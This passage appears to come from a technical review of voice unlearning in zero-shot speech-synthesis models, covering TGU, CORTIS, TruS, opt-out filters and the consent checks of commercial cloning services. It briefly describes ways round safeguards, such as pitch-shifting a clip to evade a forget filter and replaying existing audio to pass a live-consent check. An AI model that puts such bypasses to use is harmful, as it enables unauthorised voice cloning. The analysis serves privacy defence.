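| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Teacher-guided with triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
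| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

When the model had to forget one speaker, teacher-guided unlearning lowered the similarity between its generated speech and that person's clips from 0.88 to 0.77. A substituted speaker scores 0.63 on this network, so the drop covered 44 per cent of the gap between the original score and that of a different speaker. Similarity for the retained speakers fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, and the speech stayed clear.

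The encoder-guided version with triplet loss reached an AUC of 0.95, probably partly because its speech was damaged. Its similarity score was 0.48, well below the 0.63 for an unrelated person, and an automatic estimate of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5.

With 100 forget speakers, the teacher-guided version scored 0.78 for forget speakers and 0.79 for retained ones, so it barely distinguished the two groups any more. Even the encoder-guided version with triplet loss separated them only slightly, at 0.72 and 0.78. Trachu and colleagues suggest that the triplet loss fails when there are many forget speakers because pushing a vector away from one may push it towards another. Having so many would also make it harder for the network to tell the groups apart, since almost every retained speaker then has a forget speaker with a similar voice.

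A simpler possibility, which Trachu and colleagues do not discuss, is that the model trained too little on each speaker. They kept the number of updates and the share of forget clips the same in every setting, so with 100 speakers the model trained on each one about a hundredth as much as it did on the single speaker. Longer training might have recovered some of the separation.

*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* describes its results for smaller groups generously. It claims "strong privacy for up to 15 speakers", although the AUC for 15 speakers ranged from 0.64 to 0.77 and a perfect filter reached 0.91. For a single speaker, it argues that the methods neutralise cloning because similarity falls below its same-person threshold of 0.86. By that standard, the teacher-guided model also fails to clone retained speakers, who score 0.85. The paper's conclusion that worst-case leakage remains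 unresolved is more cautious, though it rests on the doubtful Max-FSSIM scores.

### Why the results differ

The gap between the models remains after rescaling, so the choice of similarity scale can't explain it. On the rescaled measure, TGU covers about 87 per cent of the distance from a copy to an unrelated voice in Voicebox, 44 per cent in StyleTTS2 and 27 per cent in F5-TTS. The estimates of an unrelated voice's score are rough, but no plausible correction would make these figures match.

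For StyleTTS2, the best explanation is probably that Trachu and colleagues trained so little of the model. In Voicebox, all 24 layers of the network that produces the spectrogram could change, and that network receives the clip directly. In StyleTTS2, the encoder that turns the clip into a vector and the decoder that turns a vector into speech both stayed frozen. One module between them had to recognise the forget speakers from a compressed description and replace their voices. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has published a run that trained all of StyleTTS2.

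The training targets also differed, since Voicebox's teacher worked without a clip, while StyleTTS2's teacher copied a random retained speaker. Trachu and colleagues think the teacher's output was the weak point, citing earlier research in which a student gained little from imitating a teacher of the same size. This could explain why encoder-guided training did somewhat better than teacher-guided training in StyleTTS2, but not why StyleTTS2 did worse than Voicebox, where the student was also an exact copy of the teacher.

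The F5-TTS result is harder to explain, because F5-TTS is the more similar model. One relevant difference is that it has no frame-by-frame phoneme labels to keep the teacher's speech in step with the forget speaker's recording. It receives the characters of the text, padded to the length of the recording, and must infer the timing of each word. Without a clip, the teacher may therefore place the words at different times, and its speech then won't fit a gap in the middle of the original recording. Lee and colleagues do not describe how they dealt with this. However, timing is at most part of the explanation, because poor timing would explain garbled speech more easily than persistent copying, and WER for the forget speakers rose only from 3.4 to 4.0 per cent.

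Poor tuning is another plausible cause. Kim and colleagues developed their settings on Voicebox, and their learning rate or balance between forgetting and retaining may not suit F5-TTS. Lee and colleagues report no search for better settings for TGU or SGU. Both methods harmed retained speakers far more in F5-TTS than in Voicebox, which suggests a problem with the shared set-up and not only with TGU's targets. Too little training is a less likely cause. At the 2026 rate of 29 hours per 10,000 updates, the main Voicebox run would take about 420 hours, close to the 430 that Lee and colleagues spent. This comparison is rough because the models and processors differ.

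Everyone who has tested TGU had a stake in the result. Kim and colleagues invented it, Lee and colleagues wanted to show that their training-free method was better, and Trachu and colleagues compared it with their own encoder-guided version. Researchers can bias such comparisons without being dishonest, because they naturally spend more effort on getting their own method to work and may run a competitor's method with default settings. This bias would raise the Voicebox scores and lower the others, which is the pattern in the data.

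The inventors have not yet addressed these results. In May 2026 Kim and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, researchers had studied the task only on Voicebox, and they left other designs to future work.

### Are unseen speakers harder or easier to suppress?

Lee and colleagues write that SGU and TGU "cannot handle unseen individuals". They tested their own method on ten unseen speakers but report no such test of SGU or TGU, so they base the claim on their understanding of how the methods work. Nothing in the training procedure supports it, because the forget loss works the same way whether or not the original model was trained on the person's speech.

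In Kim and colleagues' test on one unseen reader, TGU lowered similarity from 0.678 to 0.186, and SGU lowered it to 0.157. The word error rate was 5.1 per cent before unlearning and 5.3 per cent after TGU, compared with 5.9 per cent for real recordings of this reader, so the speech remained clear. Similarity for retained speakers was 0.630 after TGU and 0.602 after SGU. This result shows that Voicebox can be made to suppress an unseen reader's voice, but this reader may be unusually easy or hard to suppress.

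Trachu and colleagues chose their forget speakers from the training data because they expected them to be harder to suppress, reasoning that models tend to copy familiar speakers more accurately. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also tested speakers from outside the training data and found them easier to suppress than seen ones. But Trachu and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit the other models well, because neither Voicebox nor F5-TTS reliably copied seen speakers better before unlearning.

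The Voicebox scores differ slightly in the opposite direction. TGU lowered the score to 0.164 for one seen speaker and 0.186 for the unseen speaker, and the copies of the seen speaker had probably started higher, at 0.721. With one person in each group, a difference of 0.022 could easily come from the voices themselves. It could also come from the recordings, since the unseen speaker's speech was harder for the speech recogniser even before unlearning.

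## Is the voice gone from the model, or only suppressed?

After teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), Voicebox generates speech in a stranger's voice when given a forget speaker's clip. The network may have lost the ability to copy that person, or it may have kept the ability but stopped using it on that person's clips. Most of the published evidence suggests that it kept the ability. The strongest evidence is that when Kim and colleagues trained the model to suppress another person in 2026, the earlier person's voice came back.

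### The model has to recognise the person

The original model copied every speaker's voice, but a TGU model copies the voices of retained speakers and replaces those of forget speakers, even when the text is the same. Unlearning must therefore have added some way of recognising the forget speakers to the model's weights.

This is an inference from the model's behaviour, and nobody has published an examination of what happens inside a TGU model. The network did not necessarily learn a separate detector, because Voicebox already has to represent a voice to copy it. Lee and colleagues based their competing method on the premise that speaker identity lies along particular directions in a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. If so, to unlearn ten people, the network may only need to mark off ten small regions in a space it already used.

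Suppressing the voice of someone who was never in the training data puts information about them into the weights that wasn't there before, because the developer has to train the model on their recordings to make it treat their clips differently. Without that information, a zero-shot model would copy their voice from a clip as it would any stranger's. A developer who relies on the weights alone therefore can't both remove every trace of a person and suppress their voice.

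A model may recognize a person's voice even if it can no longer copy it. The training might have destroyed its ability to produce that one voice while leaving the others intact. The model would still distinguish that voice from others, and it would respond to ordinary clips just as it would if the voice were only suppressed. A better test is how easily the model can be made to copy the voice again.

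StyleTTS2 is a clearer case. Lertpetchpun and colleagues describe their aim as "capability erasure", but they kept the speech decoder frozen. If the decoder received a forget speaker's original voice vector, it would still produce that person's voice. The training can only stop the diffusion module from supplying that vector.

### Similar voices and disguised clips

Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that an unlearned model should "clearly classify" forget and retained speakers even when they resemble each other. In their test on similar-sounding speakers, the TGU model copied voices almost as closely as the original model did. On the same clips, speaker similarity (SIM) fell to 0.393 under negative gradient and 0.316 under KL divergence, so TGU seems to affect a narrower range of voices around each forget speaker.

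In 2026, Kim and colleagues scored 200 random pairs of recordings for voice similarity. Pairs from different people scored between −0.05 and 0.32, excluding outliers, and pairs from the same person scored between 0.46 and 0.90. The look-alike test's cut-off of 0.40 falls between these ranges, so the look-alikes sounded more like a forget speaker than strangers usually do.

Any boundary has to trade missed recordings of the forget speaker against wrongful refusals of other people. If it is wide enough to include the speaker's hoarse or hurried recordings, it may also include a close relative. Wrongful refusals increase with the number of deletion requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each forget speaker's region wrongly includes one other person in 10,000. With ten forget speakers, a service with a million users would refuse to copy about 1,000 of them. With 1,000 forget speakers, it would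 refuse about 95,000.

A user might also disguise a forget speaker's clip by raising its pitch. If the network no longer recognised the voice, the model would copy the raised voice, and the user could then lower the pitch of the result. Nobody has published a test of this on a TGU model, and it could fail because the network may rely on features that survive a change of pitch. The 2025 experiments used unaltered audiobook clips, and in 2026 Kim and colleagues listed attacks through the prompt among the problems they had not studied. A cold or a poor phone line could also accidentally keep the network from recognising a voice.

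### Does a random voice reveal who opted out?

Kim and colleagues call the replacement voice untraceable, and nobody could recover the forget speaker's voice from it. However, someone who already has a clip of Anna could use the model to check whether she opted out. The similarity scores of the two groups are so far apart that a few generated sentences would usually be enough. Running the same clip through another cloning system could show whether it was simply hard to copy.

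The task requires a model to copy every voice except those of the people on a list. It follows that a user can tell from the output whether the speaker in a clip is on the list, though this is again an inference. Making the replacement voice more random doesn't help, because the user can still tell that the model didn't copy the speaker.

Researchers have found the same problem in other models. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls it the Streisand effect, in which a model's unusual behaviour reveals information about the samples it was meant to forget. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) notes that an unlearned language model often gave incoherent answers to questions about the forgotten subject but stayed coherent on others. TGU avoids this giveaway because the speech stays clear. According to *Extracting Forgotten Prompts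 from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), a narrow change in a language model's behaviour can directly reveal what it was made to forget.

Someone learning that Anna opted out harms her less than a forged phone call in her voice, but it could still matter if an abusive former partner found out that she had taken precautions. If the company accepted opt-out requests only from people in its training data, the model's failure to copy her voice would also suggest that she was in that data, which retraining from scratch would have helped to hide. The test isn't conclusive, because the model might not copy Anna's voice only because she sounds like someone else who opted out.

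### A trace of the clip still gets through

Turning off classifier-free guidance, which normally moves the output away from generic speech, gives some evidence about what remains of the forget speakers' voices. When Kim and colleagues did this, SIM for those speakers rose to 0.265. That is 28 per cent of the way from a stranger's voice to the original model's copy, compared with 13 per cent at the usual setting.

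With or without guidance, a network that completely ignored the clip should score about the same as an unrelated voice. The clip may still be passing on only a broad feature, such as the speaker's sex or the sound of the room.

Kim and colleagues attribute the higher score to greater reliance on the clip. But turning guidance off can't increase that reliance for every speaker, because copies of retained speakers became less similar to their clips. Guidance may normally strengthen the random voice and mask what remains of the clip, but nobody has tested this. In any case, a faint trace of the clip is only weak evidence that the model can still fully copy the voice.

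### Training on the forget speakers again

In 2025 Kim and colleagues also tried to reverse the unlearning by training the TGU model further on the ten forget speakers. With about 15 minutes of audio for each person, SIM for these speakers rose from 0.169 to 0.735, slightly above the original model's 0.708. But the score for retained speakers fell from 0.631 to 0.303, and the model got more of their words wrong. With one minute per person, the forgotten voices did not return (SIM was 0.162), and the retained speakers' score fell to 0.226.

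Kim and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't restore the original model. They argue that the training with 15 minutes of audio produced a new synthesizer for the forget speakers' voices, which someone with the same recordings could also build from ordinary text-to-speech software. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that further training of a language model effectively produces a new model, so this kind of recovery doesn't show what the unlearned model contained.

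This is a fair reading of the 15-minute result. The one-minute result is weaker evidence about the strength of the suppression than it seems, because by then the model could hardly copy anyone. That run also had fewer training updates, so the amount of audio was not the only difference. Neither run included retained speakers, so nothing in the training preserved the model's general ability to imitate a clip. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the forgotten voices would return if that ability stayed intact.

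### A new request revives an old voice

The 2026 experiments did include retained speakers, because Kim and colleagues wanted to imitate a company that receives one request after another. They started each round of TGU from the previous round's model, using recordings of the newest forget speaker and of retained speakers, but not of anyone whose request they had already processed. The table gives SIM after each request.

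| After request | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0.164 | – | – | 0.624 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.198 | – | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |

Each reader's voice stayed suppressed only until the next request. The paper's abstract says that new requests "fully" revive earlier speakers, which is a slight exaggeration. Reader 1 regained about 80 per cent of the lost similarity and reader 2 about 73 per cent, but both readers' similarity scores are well above the 0.46 threshold for a retained voice.

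They call this catastrophic re-learning and trace it to the retain loss. In the second round, that loss trains the network to copy the voice in any clip, and no loss trains it to make an exception for reader 1, so it gradually stops making one. Developers of other kinds of model often add training on retained data to keep repeated unlearning from ruining the model, but in a zero-shot voice model this training brings back the forgotten voices.

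The results for sample-guided unlearning (SGU) fit this explanation. After three requests, SGU's scores were 0.233 for reader 1 and 0.101 for reader 2, so neither voice had returned. But its score for retained speakers had fallen to 0.315. The network was losing its general ability to imitate voices, so it had little ability left to reproduce the forgotten ones.

Kim and colleagues also limited how much each round changed the model, either by penalising the total change in the weights or by letting only 30 per cent of them change. After three requests, reader 1's score was back at 0.638 with the penalty and 0.553 with the restriction. If limited changes are enough to restore a voice, the ability to produce it was probably still in the model. This isn't proof, because a model with a general skill at imitation could also recreate a voice that had really been removed.

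*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes something similar in language models. A model recovered forgotten answers after training on examples about other subjects, provided that they had the same format as the forgotten ones. Speech training closely fits that description, because the model learns to fill a gap in each retained speaker's recording in the voice of the surrounding audio, just as it did with the forget speaker's recordings.

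Repeated unlearning can also partly reverse earlier deletions in other kinds of models. In *CATA* (2026), a classifier regained some of its accuracy on forgotten classes after later unlearning requests, and *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) reports that forgotten samples became recognisable again. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) tested small language models on a correct statement about an erased concept, using a surprise score that is higher when the model gives the statement a lower probability. One model's score rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after the erasure, then fell to 4.85 after two unrelated concepts were erased. The paper concludes that developers must recheck earlier deletions after every later edit.

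### The data-retention paradox

The obvious remedy is to include all earlier forget speakers in each new round of training, but this requires the company to keep the recordings they asked it to delete. If it deletes the recordings, it can't maintain the suppression. Kim and colleagues call this the data retention paradox.

The remedy is also expensive. Kim and colleagues put the cost of a third request at 87.5 hours if the round also covers the two earlier speakers, about three times the 29 hours for one speaker. At that rate, request number $n$ takes about $29n$ hours, and the first $n$ requests together take

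$$29\,(1+2+\dots+n) = \tfrac{29}{2}\,n(n+1)\ \text{hours}.$$

For 100 requests, that is about 146,000 hours, or nearly 17 years on the two graphics processors they used.

Deleting the recordings also makes it harder to check that the suppression has lasted. Kim and colleagues gave the model clips of reader 1 and found that the voice had returned. A company that kept no clips couldn't run this test after its next update. It would have to ask the person for new recordings or wait for someone to complain.

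### How CORTIS protects earlier requests

Kim and colleagues designed Cumulative Orthogonal Identity Suppression (CORTIS) to make suppression last without the old recordings. It uses TGU's training targets but controls which weights may change and in which directions.

CORTIS chooses the weights by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's behaviour on a set of recordings is to each weight. Researchers usually estimate it by averaging the squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For request $i$, each weight receives the score

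$$\text{saliency}_i = \frac{F_{f_i}+\epsilon}{\max\big(F_R,\,F_{f_1},\dots,F_{f_{i-1}}\big)+\epsilon}.$$

- $F_{f_i}$ is the weight's Fisher information for forgetting the new speaker.
- $F_R$ is its Fisher information for retained speakers.
- $F_{f_1},\dots,F_{f_{i-1}}$ are its values for the earlier forget speakers, which the company saved when it processed their requests.
- $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

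Suppose one weight has a value of 8 for the new speaker, 1 for retained speakers and 2 for an earlier forget speaker. Ignoring $\epsilon$, its score is $8/2=4$. Another weight has values of 9, 1 and 18, so its score is $9/18=0.5$. This second weight matters slightly more for the new speaker than the first, but changing it could undo the earlier request. CORTIS trains the 30 per cent of weights with the highest scores and freezes the rest.

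The weights that remain trainable could still move in a direction that revives an old voice, so CORTIS also restricts their direction. During each request, the program saves snapshots of the gradient, which shows where training is pushing the weights, and extracts up to 40 main directions from them. In later requests it removes any movement along those directions. If the columns of $U$ are the saved directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, every proposed change $\delta$ becomes

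$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - UU^{\top}\delta.$$

Take a model with only two weights. Forgetting Anna moved them by $(3, 4)$, a distance of 5, so the saved direction is $u=(0.6, 0.8)$. Training for Beth's request now proposes a change of $(-5, 0)$. Its component along $u$ is $-5\times0.6+0\times0.8=-3$, which would undo three fifths of the movement that suppressed Anna's voice. The program subtracts this component, $-3u=(-1.8,-2.4)$, and applies what is left:

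$$(-5,\,0)-(-1.8,\,-2.4)=(-3.2,\,2.4).$$

The new change is perpendicular to $u$, since $-3.2\times0.6+2.4\times0.8=0$. The model can still learn to suppress Beth's voice without moving back along Anna's direction. In a real network, however, the weights interact, so a change in another direction could still affect how the model treats Anna's clips.

### Five requests in a row

The table gives SIM for CORTIS over five requests.

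| After request | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | – | – | – | – | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.122 | – | – | – | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 | – | – | 0.557 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.193 | – | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.033 | 0.527 |

No forgotten voice came back, and the word error rate (WER) stayed below 3 per cent. The score for retained speakers fell 19 per cent, from 0.649 to 0.527. This was a larger drop than after a single round of TGU, but the score stayed above the 0.46 limit.

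The projection seems to matter. When Kim and colleagues kept the choice of weights but left out the projection, the scores for readers 1 and 2 were back at 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request. With the projection, the scores were 0.172 and 0.148.

However, CORTIS also trained much less than TGU. For each request after the first, it used 1,000 updates to TGU's 10,000, and its peak learning rate was a tenth of TGU's. (The paper's cost table lists 3,000 updates, but the reported 3.5 hours per request fits 1,000 better.) CORTIS therefore did much less of the training on copying retained speakers that revives old voices. Kim and colleagues do not report results for plain TGU trained on the same schedule, so some of CORTIS's advantage may come from using fewer updates and a lower learning rate.

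The test was also fairly easy in that the five readers sound quite different, with similarities between −0.12 and 0.23, whereas real requests might come from people who sound alike, such as two sisters. The result also doesn't show what would happen after hundreds of requests. To keep resource use constant, CORTIS merges the saved directions into a set of fixed size, so early speakers' directions may eventually be lost.

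Small differences in the retained scores mean little. After three requests, they were 0.568 with 20 saved directions per speaker, 0.476 with 30 and 0.557 with 40. There is no obvious reason for the middle setting to be the worst, so its lower score probably reflects variation between runs. The forgotten voices stayed below 0.19 at all three settings. Kim and colleagues list the paper as under submission on their demonstration page, so it may not yet have passed peer review.

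CORTIS only partly avoids the data-retention paradox. The company can delete the recordings, but it has to keep each person's Fisher values and the directions extracted from their training, which it computed from those recordings. Kim and colleagues reject a rival method partly because it keeps a separate model for each forget speaker, which they describe as a "deterministic function" of that person's data. Much the same objection applies to CORTIS's saved files. Nobody has shown that such files could reveal a voice, but the published tests don't rule it out.

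### Forgotten images come back too

In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested whether unlearned data leaves a trace in image classifiers. They trained small networks on 50,000 pictures in ten categories, then used various methods to unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The networks' accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50 per cent. They then trained the unlearned networks on only the retained pictures, and for several of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the aeroplane pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent.

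A network trained from scratch without the 500 pictures got about half of them right, and further training on the retained pictures barely changed this. General knowledge of aeroplanes was therefore enough for about 50 per cent, and the rest of the recovery must have come from traces of the forgotten pictures that the unlearning left in the weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning was easiest to reverse when it had moved the weights only a short distance from the original model's. They argue that if a method trains a model's outputs without also forcing the weights away from their old values, further training should easily undo the unlearning. TGU trains only the outputs, and it proved easy to reverse. This is only weak support for their argument, because nobody has reported how far TGU moves Voicebox's weights.

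A model retrained from scratch can't serve as the same kind of control in speech as it did for images. The control worked for images because the retrained network did badly on the forgotten pictures, so a network that kept a trace of them could score well above it. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical aeroplanes, the retrained network still recognised nearly all of them, and the comparison became uninformative. The same problem arises with almost every voice in a zero-shot model, because the model can copy voices it wasn't trained on. Retraining Voicebox without ten readers lowered their score by only 0.021, which leaves almost no room for a trace to show.

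Reader 1's score recovered to 0.612, which is below the typical score after retraining without a person's recordings. The result therefore can't show whether the network had retained information from reader 1's recordings or had only regained its general ability to copy a voice from a clip. All five readers in the sequence were in the original training data. Repeating the experiment with an unseen speaker would help separate the two explanations, because the original model was never trained on that person's recordings.

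## Can a voice be blocked at the moment of generation instead?

A company that runs a voice-cloning service can leave the model as it is and check each uploaded clip before using it. The service keeps a list of speaker embeddings for people who have opted out, and compares each clip's embedding with every entry. If an entry is similar enough, the service refuses the request or gives the model another person's clip to copy. Adding someone to the list requires a recording of them but no training. Later updates to the model brought voices back after teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), but they don't undo this block because the list is separate from the weights.

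### Two filters on StyleTTS2

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. In the perfect version, they told the program whether each clip came from a listed speaker. In the automatic version, the program compared each clip with all the listed speakers' recordings and treated any similarity above 0.86 as a match. After a match, both versions picked random clips from retained speakers until one scored below 0.86, and StyleTTS2 copied the voice in that clip instead.

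| Listed speakers | Filter | Similarity to clip, retained speakers | Similarity to clip, listed speakers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seen | None | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 seen | Automatic | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 seen | Perfect | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 100 seen | Automatic | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 100 seen | Perfect | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 1 unseen | None | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 1 unseen | Automatic | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
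| 1 unseen | Perfect | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The perfect filter worked as well for 100 people as for one, whereas the methods that changed StyleTTS2's weights barely worked for 100. The automatic filter protected the listed speakers just as well, but it also replaced nearly all other speakers' clips. With one unseen speaker on the list, it probably replaced roughly three quarters of other speakers' clips, judging by the retained score of 0.67.

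The automatic filter failed because it made the service useless. Lertpetchpun and colleagues misdescribe this failure when they write that the filter provides "little privacy benefit", because a service that answered every request in a random voice would also have an AUC near 0.5, and it would copy nobody.

### Where to set the threshold

The default threshold of 0.86 was a poor fit for this embedding network, and the matching rule probably led to more false matches. A clip counted as a match if it resembled any one of the listed person's recordings, so each extra recording added another chance for a false match. An operator could instead compare each clip with one average embedding per person and set a threshold for that comparison.

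Another network might also help. On WavLM-TDCNN, a threshold of 0.40 would separate almost all the random pairs of recordings that Kim and colleagues scored in 2026. Lertpetchpun and colleagues report results for only one threshold and one network, so they show that one badly calibrated filter fails but provide little evidence of how good a well-calibrated one could be.

Wrongful refusals become more common as the list gets longer, just as they do in a TGU model as the number of forget speakers increases. If a service has 10,000 people on its list and wants to refuse no more than one unlisted user in 100, the chance of a false match with any one entry has to be about one in a million. With a threshold that strict, the service would miss more of the listed people's noisy or emotional recordings.

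Mistakes are easier to correct with a filter than with a change to the weights. If the service wrongly refuses a user, they could read a sentence into a microphone to prove the voice is theirs, and the operator could make an exception. An exception would also let a listed person who has lost their voice use the service to speak as themselves.

### TruS: removing the voice inside the model

Lee and colleagues also leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method, TruS, lets the model use the listed person's clip but alters the model's activations while it generates speech. TruS works on F5-TTS, which passes the data through a stack of layers at every generation step.

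1. Run the model on clips from 30 retained speakers, one clip each. At every layer $\ell$ and generation step $t$, average the activations to get $P^{(\ell,t)}$, which represents a typical speaker.
2. When a listed person's clip arrives, take the model's activations $X^{(\ell,t)}$ at the same points. Subtract the average and scale the result to length 1:

$$S^{(\ell,t)} = \frac{X^{(\ell,t)} - P^{(\ell,t)}}{\|X^{(\ell,t)} - P^{(\ell,t)}\|}.$$

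3. Choose the layers. For each layer, compute the cosine similarity between $X$ and $P$ at every step and average it over the steps. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages across layers, select the layers that fall below $\tau = \mu + k\sigma$, with $k=1$.
4. Choose the steps. Within each selected layer, intervene only at steps where the similarity is below that layer's own average, because the speaker differs most from the typical one there.
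5. At those points, remove the component of the activations that lies along $S$:

$$\bar{X} = X - \alpha\,(X\cdot S)\,S, \qquad \alpha = 1.2.$$

Lee and colleagues write that a larger $k$ selects fewer layers, but under their formula it selects more, because it raises the threshold that selected layers must fall below. Their results fit the formula. With $k=1$, the similarity for seen speakers was 0.477, close to the 0.462 they got by steering all the layers, while $k=-1$ gave 0.567.

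For an example with two numbers in place of thousands, let the typical speaker be $P=(1,2)$ and the listed speaker $X=(5,5)$. The difference is $(4,3)$, which has length 5, so $S=(0.8,0.6)$. The component of $X$ along $S$ is $5\times0.8+5\times0.6=7$. With $\alpha=1.2$, TruS subtracts $1.2\times7=8.4$ times $S$:

$$(5,\,5)-(6.72,\,5.04)=(-1.72,\,-0.04).$$

The new component along $S$ is $-1.4$. The typical speaker's component is 2, so the program has moved the activations past the typical speaker's. Subtracting only the difference, 5 times $S$, would have given exactly $P$. The formula therefore removes some of what all speakers share along with what sets this one apart, which may cause some of the extra word errors in the tests below.

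The direction $S$ may also contain more than the voice. Averaging over 30 speakers smooths out differences in mood and microphone, but $X$ comes from a single clip, so it also reflects that clip's mood and microphone. Lee and colleagues checked this with emotional speech by ten actors. An automatic measure of how well the emotion matched the clip fell only from 0.732 to 0.723, so TruS seems to leave emotion mostly intact. Speaker similarity fell from 0.217 to 0.131, but it was low to begin with.

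### A third of the way to a stranger

The main tests used ten seen and ten unseen speakers.

| Listed speakers | SIM, before | SIM, with TruS | WER, before (%) | WER, with TruS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36 | 3.25 |
| Unseen | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03 | 3.26 |

TruS worked about equally well on speakers inside and outside the training data, lowering speaker similarity (SIM) by 0.18 in both groups. The word error rate (WER) for speakers outside the training data rose by more than half to 3.26 per cent, which is still low enough for clear speech.

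To judge a score of 0.48, one needs the score of a stranger on the same network. Lee and colleagues don't report one for real recordings, so the nearest substitute is again the 0.106 from sample-guided unlearning, which is close to the strangers' average on WavLM-TDCNN. On that basis, TruS covered about a third of the distance:

$$\frac{0.657-0.477}{0.657-0.106}\approx 33\%, \qquad \frac{0.668-0.488}{0.668-0.106}\approx 32\%.$$

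This is slightly more than TGU managed on the same model. But both TruS scores are above the 0.46 at which Kim and colleagues count a voice as preserved, if the two scales are comparable. The scores suggest a weakened copy that some listeners might still recognise. Lee and colleagues describe the suppression as strong, but they report no listening test. Some of the voice may remain because F5-TTS still receives the whole clip as context, and may be able to copy the voice again wherever TruS doesn't intervene.

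Lee and colleagues appear to have compared settings on the same speakers they report results for, which adds some uncertainty. They averaged over 30 retained speakers because that gave the lowest similarity for seen speakers, 0.477, compared with 0.535 for ten and 0.525 for 50. There is no obvious reason for 50 to be worse than 30, so part of the difference may depend on which speakers were averaged. For unseen speakers, averaging over 50 gave slightly lower similarity, 0.484, and a WER of only 2.35 per cent. Since Lee and colleagues expect most requests to come from unseen people, 50 seems the better choice.

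TruS also has to match a clip to someone on the list before it can hide the voice. Lee and colleagues propose comparing clips with a stored pool of speaker embeddings, but they don't test this step. They switch TruS on for the listed speakers and give retained speakers the original model's scores. Their results therefore assume a perfect filter. An operator who had one could refuse the clip or swap it for a stranger's, which would hide the voice more completely. Unlike a swap, TruS keeps the emotion of the original clip. This could help a film dubber who wants an actor's delivery without the actor's voice, but it does little for someone trying to prevent fraud.

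### Asking the speaker first

Commercial services mostly rely on consent. A consent check forbids cloning until the speaker agrees, so it protects even people who have never heard of the service, whom an opt-out list would miss. It is also technically easier because the program compares the clip with a single consent recording, which avoids the extra false matches that come with a longer list. A speaker who is wrongly rejected can redo the consent recording.

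In early 2025 few services made such a check. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises a March 2025 review, which found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the reviewers could "easily create" a clone with those four products from publicly accessible audio. NBC Miami identified the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked the user to tick a box saying the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the reviewers got round this by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript asked for a specific spoken statement, which was harder to fake without another cloning service.

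Speechify has since tightened its rules for software developers. According to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company stopped accepting a name and email address as proof of consent on 23 September 2026. Its server now issues a phrase that the speaker must read aloud before it expires. Speechify checks that the words match the phrase and the voice matches the one the customer wants to clone. Each phrase works only once, so an old recording of the speaker won't contain it. Voices that customers cloned under the old rules still work.

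OpenAI lets only approved customers clone voices from recordings, and it compares the voice in the sample with the voice in a consent recording. Its consent sentence is fixed for each language, so someone who obtained a recording once could reuse it. Microsoft requires speakers to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. This ties the consent to that company, although Microsoft accepts a prerecorded file.

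Some companies verify the speaker's voice only for their more elaborate cloning product, and not for instant (zero-shot) cloning, which is the easier way to copy a stranger. ElevenLabs compares fresh recordings with the training audio for its "professional" clones, which take hours to train. For instant clones, users only confirm that they have the right and the consent to copy the voice. The Turkish speech system Alania-2 makes the same distinction, and *Alania-2* (2026) states that the user's word is the only safeguard against misuse of an instant clone.

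Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has published a consent check that developers can add to their own software. In the demonstration described in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), a language model writes a new consent sentence for each session, a speech recogniser confirms that the speaker has read it, and the cloning model uses that recording as its reference clip. A forger therefore can't pair one person's consent with another person's voice. Hugging Face acknowledges that someone could produce the sentence with a different speech synthesiser. Any spoken consent check has this problem, and it gets worse as cloning systems without checks become easier to find.

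### Blocked voices

ElevenLabs also runs a filter that, according to its *What are No-Go Voices?*, detects and prevents attempts to clone voices that approximate those of prominent public figures. *An update on our preparation for elections* says the filter covers hundreds of politicians, candidates and celebrities. The company chooses the names, and neither source describes a way for private individuals to add themselves. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says the company's safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones, but gives no rates for either.

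Opening such a list to the public would mean storing many more people's voice data, which conflicts with a privacy practice some providers have adopted. *Alania-2*, for example, computes speaker embeddings in memory and never stores them, which leaves the provider with nothing to compare against if it needs to recognise a person's voice later.

### Releasing a model without its encoder

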